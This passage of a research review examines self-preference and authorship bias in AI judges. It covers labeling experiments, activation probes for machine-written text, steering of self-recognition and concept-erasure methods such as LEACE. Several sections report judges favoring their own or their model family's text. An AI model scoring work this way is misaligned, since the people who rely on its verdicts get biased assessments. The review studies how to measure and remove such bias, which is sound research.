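| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The reductions range from 30 to 62 percent, but only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reduction is large in absolute terms. The test used 500 prompts, so the fall from 2.0 to 1.2 points amounts to about four verdicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may account for some of the remaining bias.

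The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. In one, a third model rewrites both answers, which moves them away from the judge's usual style. In the other, the judge paraphrases the competitor's answer, which brings it closer to that style. Chen and colleagues also used open-ended requests, where two good answers may not contradict each other. In the reading test, the answers always disagreed about which option was correct, so the judge's own answer to the question had more influence. Style therefore seems to cause part of self-preference, and how much remains when style is removed depends on whether the judge agrees with one answer more than the other.

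### Telling the judge that a text is its own

Rewording a text changes its style, its familiarity and the clues to its authorship at the same time. Changing only the author label avoids this problem, and Chae and colleagues went further by removing the models' own prose. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of characters and events, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. The selections contained none of the models' own wording, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

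Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. But models that chose well received high scores from most judges, and two judges gave nearly everything the same few scores. After the researchers left out those two judges and accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

They then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each as "your own selection" or "another language model", whoever had made it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but for different reasons. Compared with its unlabeled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "own" selections and barely changed the others. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores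 for selections by "another language model" and left its "own" scores unchanged. When the judges reviewed research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for overall quality by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

So a judge can respond to being told that a text is its own, even when it shows no self-preference without being told. This supports one part of the recognition account, that a concept of "mine" can make a judge's verdict more favorable, but it doesn't show that judges apply the concept to unlabeled text.

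If judges favor their own text because they recognize it, but recognize it imperfectly, revealing who wrote each answer should increase self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, report that it slightly reduced self-preference. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. When authorship was hidden, a judge ranked its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

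The researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with every author named. Self-preference fell by about 8 percent, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions (95 percent interval for the change −0.15 to −0.04 positions). Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent this bias. Ansari and colleagues conclude that judges probably respond to features such as style, formatting and reasoning conventions. Their measure, like Yang and colleagues' measure, would also count a judge's general style preferences as self-preference.

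A model's name is also a weaker signal than the phrase "your own selection". A judge can use the name to identify its own answer only if it knows what it is called, and a newly released model may not. A judge that does know its name may correct for the bias it expects in itself. The medical result is therefore consistent with favoritism based on style, but it does not rule out favoritism based on a judge recognizing its own work.

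### Telling the judge that a machine wrote it

In the self-preference experiments, every candidate came from a model. Labels that distinguish machines from people have a different effect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation, had models write their own versions, and asked which version better matched the intended style. Some trials had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had reversed labels, which presented the model's text as human-written and Queneau's as machine-written.

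| Who chose, and whose text | No labels (%) | Correct labels (%) | Reversed labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's text | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's text | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |
| 14 models, text by all 14 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 |

Models were much less likely to choose the machine's text when the labels were correct, and more likely when they were reversed. Between correct and reversed labels, the share of choices that went to GPT-4's text differed by 34 points for models and 14 for people. The labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result.

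The labels influenced judgments even when the standard was objective. One exercise required a story without the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. Models chose it in 11 of 38 trials when the labels were correct, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as written by a person. People were less likely to choose it under the false label.

The size of the penalty depends on the AI's stated role. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only the statement about AI use in 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work. The reduction ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the reviewer and whether it first wrote a review. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research had no significant effect.

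The penalty for naming AI as the sole author may reflect doubts about work that nobody checked, rather than an objection to machine-written prose. A reviewer with that objection should also have reacted, at least a little, to a statement that AI had polished the prose. The sole-author statement was also the only statement of AI use in which the human authors did not take responsibility for the content, and Leysen and colleagues note that they cannot tell which part of the wording caused the penalty.

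### When the label and the style have opposite effects

Judges can rate a text more favorably when it is written in a machine's style, as with the product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues tested, but they usually rate it less favorably when it is labeled as machine-written. If a judge's internal concept of machine authorship works like the label, it counts against machine text, so erasing the concept would not remove the favoritism.

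Suppose that machine style adds *S* points to a judge's preference for machine text, and that a machine label takes away *L* points. Let *a* be how strongly unlabeled machine text activates the concept that the label activates, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strongly as the label). Favoritism toward unlabeled machine text is then

*S − aL*

Erasing the concept removes the second term and leaves *S*. The lamp judge from earlier has a favoritism of 25 points, and in this example a machine label would lower its preference by 15 points. If *a* is 0, erasure leaves the favoritism at 25 points. If *a* is 0.4, the concept has been lowering the preference by 6 points (0.4 × 15), so erasure raises the favoritism to 31.

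An "own" label raises scores, so by the same reasoning, erasing a concept of "mine" could reduce a judge's preference for its own text. If a direction mixes the judge's own authorship with machine authorship in general, the two could have opposite effects on scores, and erasing the direction might change little even if the judge used both.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured both a preference for unlabeled text and the effect of author labels in the same judges. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 30 texts, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored them from 0 to 10. The only label was the filename, which ended in a model's or person's name or gave no author.

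When the filename named no author, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own model family 0.34 points higher than predicted from the texts' general appeal and its own severity. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. But all three scored the same texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon therefore favored their own families' writing even though they penalized labels that named a model, so their preference cannot come from a concept that affects scores in the same way as a general machine label.

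This only partly supports the opposite-sign argument. People wrote none of the 90 texts, so the experiment measured a preference for text from the judge's own family, not for machine text in general. Gemini 4 Argon also scored its own family's texts 0.16 points higher when the filename said "Gemini" than when it named a rival model, so part of a label's effect can favor the judge's own family.

The direction of the label effect also varies. In Popov's test of four human-written documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher on average under model names than under a neutral filename or the author's first name. On the machine-written texts, only about 18 percent of the variance in its label effects was consistent from one text to the next. If the internal concept of authorship behaves the same way, erasing it could raise the judge's score for some machine texts and lower it for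 others.

The results from Haverals and Martin allow a rough estimate of *a*, assuming that correct and reversed labels shift the preference by equal amounts in opposite directions and that a label replaces any guess the judge has made about authorship. If judges recognized who wrote the unlabeled texts and responded as they do to labels, the unlabeled figure would be the same as under correct labels, which was 39.9 percent in the larger experiment. If they inferred nothing, it would be 52.8 percent, halfway between the two labeled conditions. The actual figure was 54.5 percent, so the estimate of *a* is close to zero. But if a label adds to the judge's guess instead of replacing it, the unlabeled figure would be near the midpoint for any value of *a* and couldn't be used to estimate it.

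The literary task also differs from the lamp experiment in that, without labels, the models chose machine text about half the time, so there was little favoritism for a hidden penalty to offset. A stronger test would measure the label effect on product descriptions, where the preference for machine text is large.

No label study has shown that unlabeled machine text activates the same concept in a judge as a label does, and these studies record only the judges' verdicts. Chae and colleagues say that no one has yet examined whether cues such as style produce the same bias as explicit labels. A later section covers attempts to steer judges internally using labels that name GPT-4 and GPT-2.

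With access to a judge's activations, researchers could change only the author label on a text, compute a direction from the resulting difference in activations, and check whether unlabeled machine and human texts differ along it. If they don't, erasing that direction should weaken the label's effect without changing the judge's favoritism. If they do, erasing it would show whether the concept of authorship had been raising or lowering the judge's preference for machine text.

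## Finding authorship in a model's activations

The label experiments record only verdicts, so researchers look at a model's activations to find out whether it represents authorship when it isn't told the author. They compute a direction from texts with known authors and test it on held-out texts. Most of this work comes from research on detecting machine-written text, so the models read texts but don't evaluate their quality.

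### Computing a direction

The human and machine texts should be paired by topic. If the machine texts were essays and the human texts film reviews, the resulting direction could mostly reflect the difference between essays and reviews, not authorship. For *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder took 8,192 BBC news articles with human-written summaries and had a model summarize the same articles in one or two sentences. The two groups of summaries therefore differ little in subject.

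The researcher then runs every text through a model with fixed weights and records activations at a chosen layer, either averaged over all tokens or taken from the last one. Which layer they choose often makes little difference. In the four small models that Ardoin and colleagues tested, probes at all layers after the first scored within about a point of each other.

Let *M* be the average activation of the machine texts and *H* the average for the human texts. The mean-difference direction is

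*v = (M − H) / |M − H|*

Dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of 1. A text's score is how far its activation lies along *v*.

A probe's weight vector usually points somewhere else, because it also depends on how much texts vary within each group. The formula for linear discriminant analysis, the type of probe that Ardoin and colleagues used, makes the difference explicit:

*w = S⁻¹(M − H)*

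*S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation varies within the groups and which entries vary together. Suppose machine texts score on average 2 units higher than human texts on a length feature with a variance of 16, and 1 unit higher on an independent style feature with a variance of 1. The mean difference, (2, 1), points mostly toward length. The probe's weights are (2/16, 1/1) = (0.125, 1), which point almost entirely toward style because length varies too much within each group to be reliable. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.55. Logistic regression, another common probe, also gives more weight to reliable features, but it finds its weights by adjusting them until the predicted labels fit the true ones.

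Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, compared the two kinds of direction in a detector. The detector computes one direction for each layer of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and measures the cosine between a text's average activation and each direction. A small classifier then combines these cosines. The paper's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, which is 50 percent for guessing.

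The researchers used four kinds of writing: scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews. When they derived a direction from one kind and tested it on another, AUROC averaged 92 percent for logistic regression and 86 percent for mean differences. In a larger collection with 27 text generators, logistic regression led by 11 points on the development set but by less than 1 point on the test set. Much of what logistic regression had learned beyond the mean difference was apparently specific to the training collection. Its lead on the test set was larger, at 2.6 points, when the activations came from Llama 2 7B.

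### Checking that a probe has found authorship

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,097 texts, however they are labeled. High accuracy on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the activations encode authorship. Even high accuracy on new texts can come from a mistake, such as splitting two summaries of the same article between the training and test sets. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, after which accuracy on the test texts should fall to 50 percent. The mean difference needs the same check, because subtracting two averages always produces a direction, even when the labels are random.

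Shuffling does not rule out that the probe relies on something that merely correlates with authorship, such as length. Ardoin and colleagues tested for this by converting the summaries to lowercase, removing punctuation, and keeping only the tenth of the pairs closest in length. The probe's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. They also trained probes on one news topic and tested them on others, and AUROC never fell below 99 percent.

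The machine texts in the test should also come from generators that the probe has not encountered. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B's activations and changed one feature of the texts at a time:

| What was new in the test texts | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Generator (Cohere, GPT-4, Llama or Mistral) | 93–99 |
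| Source (arXiv, Reddit, Yelp or news) | 94–99 |
| Language (English, German, Russian or Chinese) | 87–93 |
| Writing task (such as summarizing or restyling) | 81–95 |

The probes came close to their best performance with no more than 100 training texts, and more complex, nonlinear probes did worse. Directions from different data sets were similar, though less so across benchmarks than within one. When a model had edited a human text, the text's score rose with the amount of editing, even though the probe was trained only on texts labeled as human or machine.

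These results make it unlikely that the probes had only learned the patterns of one generator. Unfamiliar human texts are a separate problem. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that human texts differ from one another more than machine texts do, so a classifier that treats human writing as a single group can fail on people whose style or subject is new to it. A direction found using news and reviews might classify an unusual human writer's text as machine-written.

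Quality would be the most important property to match for research on judges, but these studies did not match it. Researchers could match it by keeping only pairs that readers rate as equally good without knowing who wrote them.

### What the direction picks up

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's detector reached an AUROC of at least 99.8 percent when the training and test texts came from the same source. They also tested it on RAID, a benchmark with text from chat models and from base models, which have had no chat training. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts. When trained on 500 human texts and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them, the detector caught 71 percent of the chat models' texts but only 10 percent of the base models'. After training on RAID itself, it caught almost all of both.

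The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the base models' texts, but the original directions missed most of it. Those directions mainly distinguished the style of chat models from human writing. Erasing them would leave the base models' texts easy to identify, though judges mostly read text from chat models.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva interpreted a direction by passing it through the model's last step, which normally turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The direction points toward the tokens with the highest scores. On MIRAGE, the benchmark that supplied the 500 pairs, tokens at the machine end included surnames and journal abbreviations from arXiv papers, along with words such as "foreseen" and "paralleled". Tokens at the human end included exclamation marks, "authorised" and the pound sign.

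A surname doesn't indicate whether a machine wrote the text around it, so the direction probably also reflected some of the collection's subject matter. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva caution that readings from a single layer are noisy, and some of these tokens may be there by chance. They therefore pooled the readings over many layers and data sets and repeated the analysis with four models. "Utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" appeared at the machine end in all four, while the human end had casual words such as "anyway" and "basically".

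They interpret this as a contrast between polished and casual writing, but the lists also differ in spelling. The human end includes "organise", "analysed", "programme" and "bloke", and the machine end includes "color", "behaviors" and "favorable". Some of the human texts came from the BBC, so the direction probably also separates British from American English.

Style explains much of the signal, and possibly all of it. On MIRAGE, a simple classifier that counted features such as dashes, formatting marks and stock connectives reached 76 to 82 percent AUROC, while a version of the full detector reached 94 to 99 percent. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva attribute the difference to information in the activations that their list of features misses, but a better list might capture it. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier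 distinguished student, expert and machine writing with 99.5 percent accuracy using only the rates of grammatical features. Those texts were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the result shows that near-perfect detection does not require a concept of authorship. A later section covers evidence from detectors that the direction mostly tracks typicality.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, found a related signal in a model's output probabilities. They put a standard introduction before a text, stating that an AI assistant wrote what follows in response to a user's request. They then measured how much more probable the text became:

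*gain = average of [log P(token | introduction, earlier tokens) − log P(token | earlier tokens)]*

In the base models of four small model families, machine text gained more than human text. This suggests that machine text keeps traces of having been a response, even after the original request is gone.

The EchoPrompt detector subtracts a base model's log probability for the text alone from a chat model's log probability for the text with the introduction. Without training on labeled texts, it averaged 95.6 percent AUROC over five test settings, compared with 94.9 percent for an earlier method that also compares a chat model with its base model. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human texts, where EchoPrompt caught 82 percent of machine texts and the earlier method 73 percent. Because the two methods' average AUROC scores are so close, most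 of EchoPrompt's success probably comes from comparing the chat model with its base model. Like the failure on base models' text, this suggests that a large part of what looks like machine authorship is the style of a chat assistant.

### Which model wrote the text

Ardoin and colleagues studied two signals, one that occurs naturally in a model's text and one that they planted. For the natural signal, they used probes to distinguish each model's own summaries from human summaries. The probes reached at least 98.6 percent AUROC, even when the model saw the summary without the article. Perplexity did no better than chance in that condition, so the probes had detected more than the model's overall familiarity with the text.

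The probes also worked on other models' summaries, so their accuracy isn't clear evidence of self-recognition. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B separated that model's summaries from human ones with 98.0 percent accuracy, and Ministral 3 8B's from human ones with 98.7 percent. It had therefore learned to detect machine text in general, which makes up most of the own-minus-human difference for this model. The probe for Ministral was more specific. It was 99.9 percent accurate on Ministral's summaries and 77 to 81 percent accurate on those by three Llama models. That may partly reflect length, since Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens, compared with 26 for the human ones and about 30 for Llama's.

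Ardoin and colleagues planted a signal by adding a fixed random vector, with only 0.3 percent of its entries nonzero, to a middle layer at every step while the model was writing. Two copies of the same model, each with a different vector, wrote responses to the same prompts. The researchers then fed the texts back into the unmodified model and trained a small neural network to tell from its activations which copy had written each text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99 percent. It was 89 percent after another model had paraphrased the texts. When the texts came from a model with a different architecture, the score was often close to chance.

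The planted signal shows that a text can carry a hidden mark that reappears in the activations of the model that reads it. Because the researchers put the mark there, it isn't evidence that ordinary text carries a similar mark for each model. The experiment with natural text tested only whether a model or a person had written a summary, not which of several models had written it. In an erasure experiment on an ordinary judge, there would be only the natural signal to remove.

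### A direction for claiming authorship

The directions described so far separate texts by who wrote them. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery instead looked for a direction behind the model's answer when someone asks whether it wrote a text.

The researchers first tested whether the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognize its own writing. Its texts were longer than the human ones in three of four collections, and it used length as a clue, so they cut all texts to the same length. The model could still tell its own texts from human ones when given both, but it had little or no ability to tell them from other chat models' texts. When given one text at a time, it assigned a higher probability of authorship to its own text than to the human counterpart in 52 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the collection.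 The base version scored about 50 percent.

The chat model's answers barely correlated with perplexity, even though choosing the lower-perplexity text would usually have given better results. Its claims of authorship therefore seem to depend on something other than the familiarity that Wataoka and colleagues linked to judges' preferences. Erasing the direction for these claims might leave any preference for familiar text intact.

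To find the direction, Ackerman and Panickssery asked the model who wrote a text, with answer choices such as "Me" and "Someone else". They kept 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which it had answered correctly about both. They then took the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of text at the end of the question, just before the answer. They also removed any part of the vector that reflected a tendency to produce particular words, such as "A", "Yes" or "I". Because the model's answer always matches the true author in these pairs, the vector could represent who wrote the text, what the model is about to answer, or both.

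The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, like a chat model's usual output. The texts with the lowest activation were unpleasant or highly technical. In layers 4 to 6, the vectors responded to features of the text even when the model wasn't asked about authorship. Between layers 14 and 16, activation at the final position became strongly correlated with the model's answer.

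Adding the vector at these later layers always made the model claim authorship, for both its own texts and human ones, and subtracting it always made the model deny authorship. The unmodified model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the vector added it answered "I think that I wrote this!" The effect was fairly specific. Adding the vector at layer 16 didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to an unrelated question about people's names, although subtracting it strongly had some effect. The vector was still partly tied to particular words. With it subtracted, the model chose V over I when asked for the Roman numeral for one.

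All of these experiments changed what the model said about authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery never asked it which text was better, so the experiments leave open whether the vector also influences its judgments of quality.

Removing the vector had a weaker effect than adding it. When the researchers removed it just before the answer, claims of authorship fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, whether or not the model had written the text. When they removed it from the tokens of the text itself, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53 to 58 percent of trials, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if removal had no effect. Adding the vector to those same tokens, however, could make the model switch its choice of which text it had written. The removal results are a better guide to what erasure might do, because an added vector can push an answer further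 than the model's own use of that direction would.

The vector also changed with the kind of text. Vectors from three collections of summaries and similar texts had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with one another, but only about 0.5 with a vector from a collection in which the model had continued a passage. Erasing one vector would therefore leave much of another.

Even a direction that doesn't identify the author can control whether a model claims to have written a text. G. steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model along a direction for uncertainty about the next token, using 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people. Steering to one extreme made the model claim nearly all of them, and steering to the other made it disclaim nearly all of them. Most of the effect came from changing activations before the summary. When G. changed only the activations at the summary, the model became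 less likely to claim its own text whichever way G. steered. No single direction that G. measured correlated above about 0.6 with the model's answers, so the model probably combines several sources of information when answering whether a text is its own.

### Present but not used

The base version of Llama 3 8B shows that a model can hold information about authorship without using it. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, its activations lay further along the self-recognition vector for machine texts than for human ones, as the chat model's did. But its answers about authorship were no better than chance and did not vary with those activations, and deleting the vector did not change the answers.

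A judge could likewise encode authorship without using it, so a high probe score shows only that its activations contain authorship information for an erasure experiment to remove. Quaremba and colleagues say that their probes do not establish a causal direction, and a later section covers probe directions with no causal effect.

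## How concept erasure works and what it guarantees

Methods for erasing a concept from a model's activations come mostly from research on social bias. A standard test uses activations from short online biographies, often produced by BERT, an older language model, and tries to remove information about the person's gender while keeping information about their profession. In a judge, the equivalent would be to remove information about a text's authorship while keeping information about its quality.

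### Removing one probe's direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, starts with a linear probe for the concept. A probe with weights *w* responds only to an activation's component along *w*, so subtracting that component makes the probe give every text the same output:

*x ← x − w (w · x) / |w|²*

A new probe trained on the edited activations can usually still detect the concept, so the researchers remove that probe's direction too and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common class.

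The first test of INLP used word vectors, which represent single words. Before erasure, a linear probe could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear probe's accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent, because INLP removes only information that linear probes can use.

In the earlier example of length and style, a single round is not enough. The class averages differed by (2, 1), but the probe's weights were (0.125, 1), so removing the probe's direction leaves 83 percent of the distance between the averages, nearly all of it in length. A second probe would detect the remaining difference, and removing its direction as well would erase both features completely.

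### Finding a single direction

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, a method that looks for the projection that makes even the best linear probe fail. R-LACE alternates between adjusting the probe's weights to reduce its errors and adjusting the projection to increase them. The researchers choose in advance how many directions the projection may remove. Exact projections are difficult to adjust gradually, so R-LACE searches a larger set that also contains their weighted averages.

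On the biographies, removing one direction with R-LACE worked about as well as removing 100 with INLP, and it did far less damage:

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy at predicting gender (%) | Accuracy at predicting profession (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5 percent accurate. Like INLP, R-LACE removes only information that a linear classifier can use. In a separate test on word vectors, nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90 percent accuracy after R-LACE.

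The difference between the two class averages can provide a suitable direction to remove, without a search. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing only this direction protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbors less. A later section covers research that uses the same kind of projection on search models.

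### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, gives the smallest sufficient edit as a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, transform an activation *x* as follows:

*r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])*

*E[x]* is the average activation over all texts. *W* whitens the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. *P* keeps only the part of the whitened activation in the directions that covary with the concept. *W⁺* reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

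With two classes there is only one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

*r(x) = x − d · [w · (x − E[x])] / (w · d)*

Here *d* is the difference between the class averages, *M − H*, and *w* is the discriminant probe from the previous section, *S⁻¹(M − H)*. LEACE uses the probe to estimate how machine-like a text is, then moves the text's representation back along *d* in proportion to that estimate.

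The example with length and style shows the benefit of whitening. If a text is 4 units longer than average but average in style, subtracting its component along the mean difference moves it by (3.2, 1.6), as though its length were strong evidence of machine authorship. LEACE moves it by only (0.8, 0.4), a quarter as much, because length is an unreliable sign. Both edits make the two class averages equal.

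Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any affine edit that removes the concept linearly. An affine edit multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. On the biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance and was about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

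### Why linear erasure means equal averages

Belrose and colleagues also prove that linear probes are unable to use a concept if and only if every class has the same average activation. This is because a linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation. If machine and human texts have the same average activation, any linear probe gives them the same average output.

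The proof measures a probe's success by a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy commonly used to train classifiers. Under such a loss, predictions that vary around an average never have a lower expected loss than the average prediction. If the class averages coincide, the probe therefore cannot do better than one that gives every text the same answer. If they differ, the probe can do better, because starting from weights of zero and adding a small weight in the direction of the difference reduces the cross-entropy.

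If a judge's score is a linear function of the erased activation, machine and human texts must receive the same average score, however the judge weights the features. Erasure therefore removes the whole gap in average score, including any part that comes from a real difference in quality.

### What erasure does to a judge's scores

Suppose a judge represents each text by two numbers, style and quality. Human texts average (0, 0) and machine texts average (2, 1), so the machine texts are more polished and also somewhat better. There are equally many of each, and within each group the two features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The judge's score is

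*0.5 × style + 1 × quality*

Machine texts score 2 points higher on average. They deserve one of those points for their quality, and the other is favoritism due to their style.

Because the features vary equally and independently within each group, whitening makes no difference here. LEACE simply removes the component along (2, 1):

*new style = 0.2 × style − 0.4 × quality + 1*

*new quality = −0.4 × style + 0.8 × quality + 0.5*

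Both groups now average (1, 0.5), and the gap in their scores falls from 2 points to 0. In terms of the original features, the judge's score has become

*−0.3 × style + 0.6 × quality + 1*

When two texts by the same author differ by one unit of quality, their scores now differ by 0.6 points instead of 1. A typical machine text, which has 2 more units of style than a human text of the same quality, used to score 1 point higher and now scores 0.6 points lower. A person who writes in a polished style receives the same penalty.

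A researcher can avoid this by fitting the eraser to texts of equal quality. If the machine and human texts used to compute the edit differ only in style, LEACE removes style and leaves quality intact. On the original texts, the edited judge still scores machine texts 1 point higher, entirely because of their quality. A probe could still detect authorship in those texts from their quality. The edit would therefore fail a test that requires authorship to be undetectable, even though it removed all of the favoritism and nothing else.

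Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, built a similar balance into a benchmark for predicting whether Stack Exchange answers are helpful, a task similar to an evaluator's. The data contain equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful answers from, for example, authors with high and low reputations. The researchers erased traces of the authors by removing the directions that covary with the authors' self-descriptions. In many settings, this reduced the differences in how the predictor treated groups of authors. It sometimes worked better than erasure with explicit labels, but it could also make the helpfulness predictions less accurate.

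*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE with SPLICE, which removes a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen label. In the example with style and quality, if SPLICE preserved covariance with quality, one unit of quality would add 1.5 points and one unit of style would subtract 0.75. The judge would respond to quality more strongly than before, but the average gap would still be zero. No linear erasure fitted to these texts can keep the 1-point lead that the machine texts deserve.

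### Where the guarantee ends

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal verdicts. Suppose every human text scores 0 after erasure, while 80 percent of machine texts score 1 and the rest score −4. Both groups average 0, but the machine text wins 80 percent of comparisons. Checking whether a text scores above 0.5 would also identify its author correctly 90 percent of the time. The proof for LEACE covers a probe's average loss, not its accuracy, so researchers should measure both.

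*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) includes a result that applies to a judge's verdicts. If a judge passes machine texts 10 percentage points more often than human texts, and the two groups are equally large, someone can use the verdict alone to guess whether a text is human or machine with 55 percent accuracy. So if no linear probe exceeds 52 percent accuracy, a linear pass-or-fail judge's pass rates for the two groups can differ by at most 4 points.

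This protection fails when a judge chooses among more than two answers, such as grades from 1 to 10. For example, activations might lie in a plane, with human texts in the upper right and lower left quadrants and machine texts in the other two. Both groups can have the same average, and no straight line separates them. But a linear model with four outputs can assign a different grade to each quadrant, so the grade is enough to tell whether a human or a machine wrote the text. In experiments on the biographies, models with four to eight outputs recovered gender almost perfectly after R-LACE.

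The researchers trained those models to leak gender, so an ordinary judge may not behave this way. But LEACE's results on the biographies suggest that ordinary training can restore some of the bias. Before erasure, the profession classifier's success rates for men and women differed by 0.198 on a summary measure across professions. Erasure reduced the difference to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. A developer who erases authorship and then retrains the judge's final layer could also see some of the favoritism return.

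Erasing authorship across a whole collection can also leave differences within parts of it. If a judge overrates machine-written product descriptions by 1 point and underrates machine-written film summaries by 1 point, the biases average to zero across equal numbers of both, and linear erasure may leave each unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this in INLP by training each probe on examples from a single profession. Researchers studying judges could likewise test for authorship within each type of text.

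The layers after an edit are nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear probe misses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an example in a vision model whose training continued with LEACE applied at layer 9. At that layer, a new linear probe for an image's background reached an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. LEACE had made the class averages equal, but the classes still varied in different directions, and the next layer could turn that difference back into a linear signal. A judge with fixed weights cannot learn this workaround, although its existing layers may already compute something similar.

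*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes another concept that returned after erasure. LEACE removed a measure of spatial extent from the output of the model's first block, reducing a linear probe's *R²* (the share of variation it explains) from 0.903 to about zero. Probes could read the measure again later in the model, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the model recomputed the same representation or formed a new one.

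Information can also survive at other token positions. If a researcher fits LEACE to activations averaged over all the tokens of each text, the edit makes those averages equal, but machine texts might still differ in one direction at the beginning and in the opposite direction at the end. Attention gives tokens unequal weights, so the model could recover the difference at later positions.

The guarantee is exact only for the texts used to fit the eraser. On new biographies, a small amount of gender information remained after applying the projection found by R-LACE. Text from a new generator could cause a larger error. In the example with style and quality, suppose a new model writes texts that average (3, 0), with more style than the original machine texts but no better quality than the human ones. The unedited judge would overrate them by 1.5 points, and the edited judge would underrate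 them by 0.9.

### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can restore a concept, researchers can erase it at each layer in turn. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's input, apply it, and run the edited activations through that layer. They then fit a new eraser to the next layer's input, and continue to the end of the model. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might not fully remove the concept.

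They tested concept scrubbing by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven language models. The table shows the resulting loss for four of them, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL is an earlier method that removes directions covarying with the concept but does not whiten the activations. The last column shows the loss when predictions are based only on token frequency.

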